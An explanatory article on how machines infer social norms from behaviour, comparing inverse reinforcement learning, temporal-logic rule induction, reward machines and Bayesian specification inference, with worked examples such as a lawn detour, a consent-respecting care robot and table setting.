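# How machines infer norms from observed behavior, by learning rewards or by inducing rules

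## Norms, rewards and what an observer sees

Norm inference is working out a group's rules from what its members do, how they correct one another and what they approve or condemn. Children do it, and so do adults who change countries or jobs. Computer scientists have built programs that attempt parts of it, mainly using methods for guessing what an agent wants from how it acts and for inducing explicit rules from examples.

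The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different members in different situations. More narrowly, a norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not each of them wants to. An obligation is a norm that requires something, such as returning what one has borrowed, and a prohibition is a norm that forbids something, such as walking on a college lawn. Some norms apply to everyone and others only to people in a certain role, so a newcomer has to learn whom a rule applies to as well as what it requires or forbids.

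Members of a group maintain norms through sanctions, which are reactions that show disapproval of someone's conduct. The encyclopedia entry counts many behaviors as enforcement, including corrections, disapproving postures, gossip, ostracism and physical violence. Much of this is hard for an outsider to see, and the only visible sign may be a raised eyebrow.

Unlike a norm, a regularity is only a pattern in what people do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth-brushing. Nearly everyone brushes in the morning, but nobody's brushing depends on whether the neighbors brush, and a purely behavioral account could not tell this habit from a shared rule of fairness. Norms can also exist without a matching regularity. The same entry recounts Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers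 who hunted alone and avoided accepting gifts so that nobody could call on them to share or reciprocate. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found very few, but the effort people made to avoid these obligations showed that they had a norm of reciprocity. This is one reason many theorists, including Bicchieri, define norms partly by what people believe others expect of them.

### From behavior to reward

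Many machine methods begin with a single agent who wants something. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes acting step by step. It has a set of states (for a walker in a park, the places where she might stand), a set of actions (such as a step north or east) and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the walker got there.

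A reward function R gives a number to each state. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state. An agent that follows a policy passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the value of the policy is the expected total

R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest value.

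Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behavior, the reverse of reinforcement learning. Russell stated the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated it for Markov decision processes (MDPs) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They suggested that a machine might acquire a skill by recovering an expert's reward function, and that a scientist might use IRL to find out what a natural system is optimizing.

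They also met the difficulty that has followed the field since. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls it degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since every policy is then as good as every other. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic, to prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. (Later authors proved how far the ambiguity extends.)

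Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give an example with four states in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one state, the agent's chosen action keeps it there with probability 0.4 and sends it to each of two other states with probability 0.3. From those states it heads back to the first. This behavior fits a reward in any of the three states, because the agent may value the first state itself or return to it only to reach one of the other two.

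### People who choose well, but not always

Ng and Russell's formulation assumed optimal behavior, and people are not optimal. They get lost, lose interest and misjudge distances. Under strict optimality a single slip would rule out the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore let the better action be merely the more likely one. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

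P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

so the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. The number α expresses how far the learner trusts the agent to choose well. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1. With α = 0 the agent picks the better one half the time, with α = 1 about 73% of the time, and with α = 3 about 95%.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that two paths with equal reward are equally likely. They fitted the model to GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that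 always predicts the fastest route.

What an observer should learn from a driver's route depends on whether the observer models the driver as choosing whole paths or individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Under the path model, each route has probability one third. Under the action model, the driver first picks a direction and, if that leads onto the shared stretch, picks again where the two routes split, so the separate route has probability one half and the others one quarter each. The model therefore partly determines how surprising a route is, and hence how much the observer can learn from it.

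Some such assumption is unavoidable. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) cite a "no free lunch" result that an observer who assumes nothing about how an agent plans can in general infer nothing useful from its behavior. They add that even when the inference succeeds, a single reward function is a poor summary of a person because it hides traits such as a clinician's aggressiveness or the flexibility of her decisions. The taxi model has this limitation too. Its designers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors. If drivers avoided a turn because other drivers would hoot at them, the model would assign that turn a penalty, exactly as it would if they disliked steering.

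### A reward, a constraint or a rule

Suppose a learner watches people in a park walk around a lawn when cutting across would be shorter. It could try to infer at least three things from this.

The learner could infer a reward function that gives each patch of grass a negative number. Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task, since the learner can compute a new policy from it when the surroundings change, for example when someone digs up a path. The weakness is that a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If a banknote blows onto the grass and is worth enough, the learner predicts that people will cross.

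A constraint rules out certain states, actions or histories regardless of the reward they would bring. A learner that infers such a constraint predicts that people will leave the banknote alone. It can also separate the constraint from the walkers' destinations and apply it to its own tasks, even if those are very different from the walkers'.

An explicit rule is a statement with conditions, such as "keep off the grass, unless someone on it needs help". It can have exceptions and refer to the past, which an ordinary reward function handles badly. Ramachandran and Amir define rewards on the current state alone and assume that the agent's choices do not depend on what happened before. An obligation to return a borrowed umbrella fits such a model only if the state description records who lent what to whom. People can also read a rule, dispute it and cite it when they rebuke someone.

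A learner that only needs to behave like the walkers may need none of these in its true form. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is less reassuring for norms, because close imitation in familiar surroundings does not settle what the learner will do about the banknote.

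### What one detour is worth

An observer can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief given new evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. To get the posterior of a hypothesis, the observer multiplies its prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

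Take one person who walks round the lawn. The observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that a norm forbids walking on it. If the norm exists, a walker takes the detour with probability 0.9. If not, some walkers still go round for reasons of their own, with probability 0.3. The posterior is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

One detour has roughly doubled the probability of a norm, but the norm is still less likely than not. A detour is three times as likely with the norm (0.9) as without it (0.3), so each further detour by a different, independent walker multiplies the odds by three. The probability rises to about 0.69 after the second detour and 0.87 after the third. Crossing the grass is stronger evidence against the norm than a detour is for it, because the probability of crossing is 0.1 with the norm and 0.7 without, so one crossing divides the odds by seven.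 If the paved path is so convenient that nine walkers in ten would use it even without a norm, a detour provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.2.

With α set to 1, the noisy-choice formula translates a detour probability of 0.3 into an advantage of about 0.85 for crossing, and a probability of 0.9 into a disadvantage of about 2.2. A penalty of roughly 3 on the grass accounts for the difference. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner uncertain about the reward does best, on average, by following the policy that is optimal for the mean of its posterior. After one detour the learner assigns the norm a probability of 0.43, so the mean penalty is 0.43 × 3, or about 1.3, which outweighs the 0.85 advantage of crossing. A learner designed to act as the walker would want should therefore go round too, even though it assigns the norm a probability below one half.

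### Why narrow rules gain quickly

Observers also have to infer how broadly a rule applies. Suppose a park keeper points out places where nobody may walk, choosing each at random from those the rule covers. If the rule h covers |h| places, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n examples together have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. Among rules that cover all the examples, those that cover fewer places therefore make the examples more probable. Psychologists call this the size principle.

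Suppose a narrow rule protects only the 4 flower lawns, a broad rule protects all 20 patches of grass, and an observer at first thinks the broad rule is ten times as likely. The keeper then points to three flower lawns. Each example favors the narrow rule by a factor of 20/4 = 5, so that rule's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.33 after the first, 0.71 after the second and 0.93 after the third. The broad rule is consistent with all three examples, but it becomes less likely because, if it were true, it would be a coincidence that the keeper pointed only to flower lawns.

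Observed conduct can be evidence of a norm in the same way. If ten equally attractive routes lead through the park and a ban on walking on the grass leaves six of them, each walk along one of the six has probability 1/10 without the ban and 1/6 with it. Five such walks are about 13 times as likely with the ban as without it.

All of this depends on how the examples arise. If the observer picks places herself and asks the keeper whether each is off limits, both rules predict the same answers for flower lawns, so asking about three of them does not change her beliefs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle, known from research on word learning, can help explain the fine distinctions people draw between moral rules. Whether people generally reason this way is less clear. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle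 in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but even then not consistently.

### A taste, a habit or a norm

The figure of 0.3 in the lawn example is an average over people who detour for different reasons, and those differences are the hardest part of the problem. Some dislike wet shoes, some have taken the same path for years, and the rest go round now and then for no particular reason. Suppose that, where there is no norm, one walker in five has a fixed dislike or habit and detours with probability 0.9, while the others detour with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.3, and one detour still gives 0.43.

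If the observer watches the same person day after day, it soon becomes unlikely that the person detours only occasionally. But a norm and a private dislike predict the same behavior, so their relative odds stay the same. The probability of a norm reaches 0.53 after the second detour and can never exceed 0.56, however long the observer watches. Watching different people helps if their tastes are independent, but not if everyone dislikes the lawn because it is boggy.

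Other events, such as scoldings, can help distinguish a norm against crossing from a dislike of mud. If the probability that a bystander scolds someone for crossing is 0.2 where there is a norm and 0.01 where people merely dislike mud, a single scolding multiplies the odds of a norm by 20. A crossing without a scolding lowers them by only about a fifth.

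## A care robot that must remember consent: learning a reward against learning a rule

Scoldings and other extra evidence don't help a learner that cannot represent the norm. Some norms depend on what happened earlier, like the duty to return a borrowed umbrella. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) of Tufts University built a test around one such norm to compare IRL with norm inference, by which they meant learning an explicit rule from behavior.

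The example is a robot that looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. At each step, there is a 10% chance that the person consents to care and a 10% chance that they withdraw consent. On the other 80% of steps they give no signal, and their last signal still applies. The robot can either give care or not. The state records whether the person has just consented, whether they have just withdrawn consent, and whether the robot gave care on the previous step. It does not record the last signal if that came on an earlier step.

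### The norm as a formula

Kasenberg and colleagues wrote the norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences. LTL starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "consentGiven". The usual connectives join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". Four more operators refer to time:

- X p means that p holds at the next step.
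- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q will hold at some point and that p holds until then.

The consent norm is

G( (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)) )

The formula means that whenever the person has just consented, the robot gives care next and keeps giving it until the person withdraws consent, and whenever the person has just withdrawn consent, the robot gives no care until the person consents again. The formula uses X because careGiven describes the robot's previous action, so a choice made now shows up one step later. The formula requires nothing before the first signal.

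### Why the reward learner failed

A planner that followed the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and a robot then followed the best policy for that reward. Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials, and in every one the robot took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps, about as often as if it had chosen by coin toss.

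Their explanation is that standard IRL infers a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step. The best action for such a reward depends only on the current state, but the right action here depends on the last signal. If the state held only the current signal, the robot would have to treat all quiet steps alike, although half of them follow consent and half follow a withdrawal. Whatever it did, it would be wrong on half the quiet steps, or 40% of all steps.

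However, the state in the experiment also records whether the robot gave care on the previous step. The robot could use this as a memory, obeying a signal when there is one and otherwise repeating its last action. This policy depends only on the current state, and it follows the norm from the first signal onward. A reward of 1 for each action the policy picks would make it the best policy. Kasenberg and colleagues let rewards depend on the action as well as the state, so their definition allows this reward. Their claim that a Markov reward cannot capture the norm is therefore too strong for the robot they describe.

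The IRL program probably failed for a narrower reason. It assigned a reward to each of the six states and none to the actions. In this environment the next state depends on the robot's action and a random signal, but not on the current state. So whichever action is better in one state is better in all six, and the best policy is always to care or never to care (or the two are tied). Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the 30% to 70% range. The broader argument would hold for a robot whose attempts at care sometimes failed, because its last action would no longer be a reliable record of the last signal and it would need a separate memory.

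### From behavior to a formula

A learner that writes norms as formulas can build that memory from the formulas themselves. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a method for doing this.

The program translates a candidate formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that moves between them depending on which propositions are true at each step. For the consent norm, its states must distinguish "no signal yet", "consent stands" and "consent withdrawn". An endless run satisfies the formula if it keeps returning to certain states and visits certain others only finitely often.

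Next, the program pairs every state of the world with every internal state of the automaton, which gives a larger MDP called the product MDP. A quiet step after consent and a quiet step after withdrawal are now different states, so the best action again depends only on the current state.

The program then needs a measure of how badly a path breaks the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz define the violation cost as the smallest number of steps one must skip for the rest of the path to satisfy the formula, with a skip at step t counting as γᵗ. Take the formula "always good" and γ = 0.9. A path that is bad only at steps 2 and 5 has a violation cost of 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or about 1.4, while a path that is bad throughout has a violation cost of 10. A yes-or-no test would treat the two as equal failures. In the product MDP, the automaton ignores a skipped step and the agent receives a penalty of 1.

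A formula that is always true has zero violation cost whatever anyone does, so the program can't judge formulas by low violation cost alone. It therefore scores each formula by taking the demonstrator's violation cost and subtracting that of an agent choosing at random. The demonstrator satisfies a good formula far better than chance, so its score is strongly negative, while the formula that is always true scores zero.

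The second objective is the formula's length, measured in symbols. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not specify how much fit to give up for a shorter formula. They keep every formula unless another is both shorter and a better fit, and leave the choice among the remaining formulas to the designer.

To search for formulas they used genetic programming, which breeds candidates by swapping and altering their parts. Each run had 100 formulas and lasted 50 generations, and they made 20 runs per test. They considered only formulas that begin with "always". (Others have since put a prior over formulas and used Bayes' rule instead.)

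### What the search found

The first test, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad one. If the agent tries, it reaches the good state with probability 0.01, and if it does not try, it lands in the bad one. The demonstrator aimed at "always good" and tried at every step, but it reached the good state only once in three ten-step demonstrations.

When the search scored formulas on the states that occurred, it returned the right one, "always good", in only 2 of 20 runs. In the others it returned "always false", which nothing can satisfy but which fitted the record about as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz then scored formulas on the actions the demonstrator chose and what those actions could be expected to achieve, and all 20 runs returned "always good". Similarly, a commuter who leaves early every day and still arrives late may well hold a norm of punctuality, but you couldn't tell from the arrival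 times alone.

In the second test, CleaningWorld, a vacuum robot has to clean a room and recharge when its battery runs low. The demonstrator's rule was to vacuum until the room is clean. The search never returned this rule, and in all 20 runs it returned "the room is always clean" and "it is always the case that the room will eventually be clean". The true formula came up during the search, but the "eventually" formula was shorter and scored slightly better.

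Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behavior better, since they lead to identical conduct. That is true in this room, but elsewhere a robot whose duty is to ensure the room is clean can let someone else vacuum, while a robot whose duty is to vacuum cannot. Human norms often depend on this difference.

The two Tufts researchers also concede that a reward function could express the goal in both tests and that IRL would probably find it faster. When their own search scored actions, it took about nine hours per run on CleaningWorld, which has only 77 states.

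Kasenberg and colleagues showed that LTL can express the consent norm and that a planner can follow it, but they did not learn the norm from data. They wrote that norm inference could find it in principle, but that the search would take a long time in practice. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, and the consent formula has 15 symbols, while none of the formulas that came up repeatedly in the 2017 tests had more than five.

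### Norms where there are none

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the demonstrator followed no norm and tried to collect as much reward as it could. It moved on a 4×4 grid whose cells had random rewards, and each move had a 20% chance of going astray. From 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, the norm inference program produced formulas about which cells to be in, and a planner then followed them. Over 50 trials, the planner often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator, though the results are reported in a scatter plot without a summary statistic.

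This is not very surprising, because an agent with a fixed reward for each cell will mostly head for a good cell and stay near it, and "always be in that cell" is a short formula for that behavior. Kasenberg and colleagues compare the method to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it does.

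This is reasonable for prediction, but it is a warning against treating the formulas as evidence of norms, because the program returned "norms" for agents that had only tastes. Any behavior that differs enough from chance will get a formula. The G in LTL means "always", not "ought", so the program finds a regularity in the sense of the previous section. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, acknowledged that LTL has no explicit operators for duties and left temporal logics that have them to future work.

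### "Add it to the state"

IRL can handle the care robot with an ordinary reward if the state stores the last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but they ask how anyone would know in advance what to store. They consider three answers.

The first is that designers will foresee every fact about the past that matters. This seems plausible for a care robot, since anyone building one would think of consent. It is much less plausible for a machine that has to learn unfamiliar norms, because knowing which facts matter is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Designers can also easily misjudge what a state contains, as with the care robot, where a record of the last action turned out to be enough memory.

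The second answer is to store the full history. With three possibilities at each step (consent, withdrawal or silence), 30 steps allow about 200 trillion histories, so a learner would almost never see the same one twice.

The third is to let the learner work out what to remember along with the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that this is what norm inference does, because the automaton stores only the history that the formula needs. They grant that some other mechanism might do the same for rewards, and mention recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step.

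Critics can also object that someone has to supply the proposition "consentGiven" before the search begins, and that the method cannot discover that a nod counts as consent. The authors accept this and reply that IRL also needs a list of relevant features. Both methods need a designer to name the events that matter, but standard IRL also needs the designer to say which of them to remember. Norm inference doesn't need that second step, which is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the failure rate in the consent test suggests.

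### What a reward on the present state can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of Markov rewards in general. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of paths, and proved that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable: always north, south, east or west. If a reward makes all four policies optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell. Wandering at random is then just as good, though the task forbids it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition: a reward can single out a set of policies only if the set contains every policy that chooses, in each state, from a fixed list of actions for that state.

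Many conventions fail this condition. Suppose people on a path may keep left or keep right as long as they do not switch. An observer who watches one walker keep left can easily find a reward that fits, but that reward will make keeping right a mistake. A reward can express one person's behavior here, but not the rule that permits it.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, which weakens the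 claim that rewards carry over well to new surroundings.

These results hold for rewards defined on the same states as the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later work in which a simple way of enriching the state removes one of the counterexamples. For the grid, adding the direction of the last move would be enough. The defense of IRL then holds again, provided that someone knows what to add.

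### Rewards with memory

A reward machine is one way to supply the missing memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite state machine that specifies a reward function. Events move the machine between internal states, or nodes, and the current node determines which rewards apply. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail. In the first node, the agent earns nothing. Picking up the mail moves the machine to the second node, where delivering it earns a reward. A machine for the consent norm would need one node that rewards giving care and another that rewards withholding it, and the person's signals would switch the machine between them.

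Designers originally wrote such machines themselves. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) showed how to learn one from behavior when the learner sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. If an agent in the same place acts differently after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair at different nodes. It then applies ordinary IRL to fill in the rewards.

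On a task of patrolling four rooms in order, it recovered the true reward machine except for the names of the nodes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) had addressed the same problem with a posterior over reward machines. Kasenberg and colleagues allowed for this mechanism in their third answer.

For this guarantee, Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows how likely the agent is to take each action after every history up to a certain length, which no finite set of demonstrations can reveal exactly. It is enough for this length to be the number of states times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. For the care robot, with six states and three nodes, that would be 54 steps, though histories of six to nine steps were enough in their own examples.

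In one of their examples, which is close to a prohibition, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. The robot acted at random both after finishing properly and after breaking the ban, so an observer could not tell from its behavior which had happened. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behavior. Sanctions or remorse after a violation would have given the learner some evidence of the ban.

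*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) makes progress on the case where the learner does not observe the propositions either. It describes the problem as ill-posed because several machines can explain the same policy.

Once rewards have memory, the contrast that the consent robot was meant to illustrate mostly disappears. Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner minimizes a running total of penalties on the product MDP, which makes it a reward maximizer with a memory. The formula's remaining advantage is that people can read it. (Whether a norm can be one person's reward at all is a separate dispute.)

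### When norms conflict

The norm inference described so far returns one formula for everything the demonstrator does, but people usually have several norms as well as their own aims. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz took a list of formulas as given and learned how much weight the demonstrator puts on each. A path's total violation cost is the weighted sum of its violation costs for each formula. The learner uses the previous section's noisy-choice model to predict choices from these totals, and adjusts the weights until the predictions are as close as possible to the observed choices.

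They tested this on a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Its goal is to be in the top-left cell, and it should stay out of the cell between them. The learner also received two false norms as distractions, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". It learned from ten episodes of ten steps for each set of weights.

| What the demonstrator does | True weights: seek good cell, avoid bad cell | Learned weights for the same two | Learned weight on false norms |
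|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| Goes round through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

The learner found the right kind of behavior each time but not the exact weights, because a range of weights produces the same route. For example, the demonstrator goes through the center whenever avoiding the bad cell matters between 1.82 and 9.5 times as much as reaching the good one.

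In the last row, the demonstrator still valued the good cell a little but found the trip too risky. The learner gave this value no weight and assigned 0.066 to "never be in the good cell", so it mistook a choice to give up the cell for a rule against entering it. The resulting policy was also wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that an algorithm setting caused this, and a different setting usually gave better results.

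When people follow norms while pursuing their own goals, the method's output doesn't distinguish the two. The wish to reach one cell and the duty to avoid another are both weighted formulas. A demonstrator who cares enough about the good cell will walk through the bad one, so these norms can be outweighed, like a penalty on the grass. The method also needs the candidate norms in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. In 2018, Kasenberg left learning the norms and their weights together to future work.

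### Obligations in a supermarket

In 2025 the same laboratory tried a much simpler method. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* describes the earlier LTL methods as feasible only in small domains and as having no explicit obligations or prohibitions. The new learner watches agents who obey the norms. If it has seen only one action in a state, it marks that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it marks them all as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

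They tested it in a simulated supermarket, where the task was to fetch a basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner marked a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 places where it had a choice. With so few options left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed over 1,000 attempts to become reliable. An IRL program recovered a reward similar to the demonstrator's, but took about 50 hours.

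The learner is fast, but most of the 278 obligations it recorded are probably not norms. The demonstrator was a program that lost a point for every step and gained 1,000 for reaching the basket, so many of the recorded obligations are steps on the shortest route there. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action marked as obligatory may just be the best available.

A second algorithm looks for more general rules by comparing two shopping trips, finding the places both shoppers visited, and recording which facts changed there. It inferred that a shopper must eventually have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. The simulator monitors twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and taking someone else's cart. The algorithm learned none of these norms as a prohibition, though the duty to pay is close to the ban on shoplifting.

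Neither algorithm would solve the consent problem as it stands. If a care robot's state held only the current signal, the demonstrations would show care sometimes given and sometimes withheld in the same state, when the person gives no signal. The first algorithm would mark both actions as permitted, so the robot could give care that the person had refused earlier. Scheutz and Little suggest reward machines for tracking which norms apply when.

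## A robot that learns to set a table: inferring temporal rules from a few demonstrations

The genetic search for LTL formulas took hours on small problems and left a designer to choose among the results. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues at MIT searched a smaller family of formulas and gave each one a probability. They called the method Bayesian specification inference and tested it on demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) extended it to learn from bad executions as well as good ones.

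### The rules the learner can consider

Every rule in the family is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause follows one of three templates:

- Something must always hold, written G τ. For example, the hands never come too close to the centerpiece.
- Something must eventually happen if a condition holds at the start, written π → F ω. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of the 2019 paper, give the example of a dessert spoon, which must go on the table if the menu includes dessert.
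- One thing must come before another, written π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). For example, if the meal calls for a large plate, the small plate stays off the table until the large one is on it.

A designer supplies the candidate conditions and subtasks, and a program that uses the sensor data to determine whether each is true. The learner only has to choose which clauses belong in the rule. This makes the search manageable but leaves out many norms. For instance, the care robot's consent norm switches on and off with each signal, but these templates only check conditions at the start.

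### Prior, likelihood and sampling

Shah and colleagues include each candidate "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. They tried several priors for the order of subtasks. The simplest puts all subtasks in one sequence. A chain prior shuffles the subtasks into a row and cuts the row after each one with probability 0.3, so order matters within a piece but not between pieces. A tree prior makes each subtask precede everything below it on its branch and tends to produce longer chains.

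The learner calculates a rule's likelihood by counting its clauses. A rule with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of clauses kept and broken, and only one keeps the whole rule. The learner treats all combinations as equally likely by chance, so each extra clause that a demonstration keeps doubles the rule's likelihood. As with the size principle, when two rules both fit the demonstrations, the stricter one gains likelihood faster. A rule that a demonstration breaks keeps a small probability, because people make mistakes. Shah and colleagues set this probability so that one demonstration that breaks a rule cancels four that keep it.

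The single-sequence prior allows about 20 million rules even for eight pieces of tableware and one centerpiece. The program therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from rule to rule so that the share of time it spends at each one approximates that rule's posterior probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100.

### What it learned

A learned rule's score is the number of clauses it shares with the true rule divided by the number of clauses that appear in either. A score of 1 means the two rules are identical.

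In the synthetic tests, an agent moved around a plane, avoiding threats and visiting points of interest. When it had to visit four points in a fixed order, the model recovered the exact rule with the chain prior, given enough demonstrations, but had not done so with the tree prior after 30. When there were five points and no required order, ten demonstrations were enough to make the true rule the most probable under both priors. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gave no extra credit for strictness, and it favored simple rules that fitted every demonstration but were uninformative.

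Six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked the tableware and the participants' wrists. Which pieces they had to place depended on the food. The true rule had 12 clauses. One required avoiding the centerpiece, eight required placing the pieces needed for the meal, and three required the large plate to be placed before the small plate, and both before the bowl.

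With the chain prior, the true rule was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule had one extra clause, which required the fork to come before the spoon. The participants had broken that clause in only four demonstrations.

By the measure above, a rule with one extra clause scores 12/13, or about 0.92, so a rule could reach the "over 90% similarity" that Shah and colleagues report and still include a requirement that nobody set. They count extra ordering requirements as harmless, since a robot that puts the fork first still sets the table correctly. That is reasonable for a robot that sets tables, but a robot that judged other people's tables would find fault with four correct ones.

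### Fork before cup

A smaller example shows how a learner can infer a rule from such an accident. Suppose it only has to learn whether a fork and a cup must be placed in a particular order. The chain prior assigns a probability of 0.3 to the order being free, 0.35 to the fork having to come first, and 0.35 to the cup having to come first. Three people set the table, and all happen to place the fork first.

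Each demonstration doubles the odds of "fork first" against "no order", raising the probability of the fork rule to about 0.7 after the first, 0.82 after the second and 0.90 after the third. If people actually choose the order at random, three demonstrations will agree one time in four, and the learner will then assign 90% probability to a rule that does not exist. Eight pieces make 28 pairs, so about seven pairs will appear in the same order in all three demonstrations by chance. After ten demonstrations, the expected number is about 0.05.

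More demonstrations help the learner rule out coincidences, but not shared habits. Suppose that 95% of people put the fork down first, perhaps because it is nearer, though nobody minds either way. Three fork-first demonstrations would then have probability 0.86 without any rule, so they should raise the odds of a rule by a factor of only 1.2. But the learner multiplies the odds by eight, because its likelihood doesn't account for habits. Such a habit probably explains the fork and spoon result.

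The likelihood also counts some demonstrations that provide no evidence. A meal that needs no fork automatically satisfies "if a fork is needed, it comes before the spoon," but including that clause still doubles the likelihood.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted IRL to compute the posterior of a rule using a model of the environment. In principle, this gives less credit to an order that the environment makes likely anyway, but it doesn't discount an order that comes from the demonstrator's habit. Another remedy is to vary the environment to get more informative demonstrations from the expert, as in later work that Shah and colleagues cite. Here, that would mean putting the cup nearer than the fork and watching again.

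### Counterexamples and labels

Suppose a fourth person puts the cup down first and the table is fine. If one exception cancels four supporting demonstrations, the odds of the fork rule fall by a factor of 16, and its probability drops from 0.90 to 0.37. (This is a simplification, since the published penalty applies to whole formulas.) Two more fork-first demonstrations would bring it back to 0.70. Because the learner allows for mistakes, it can still infer a rule that people occasionally break. Counted this way, the four exceptions at the dinner table cancel only 16 of the 67 supporting demonstrations.

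If a teacher instead puts the cup down first and labels the result as wrong, the "no order" rule becomes less probable, because it allows that result. With the same factor of 16, the probability of the fork rule rises above 0.99.

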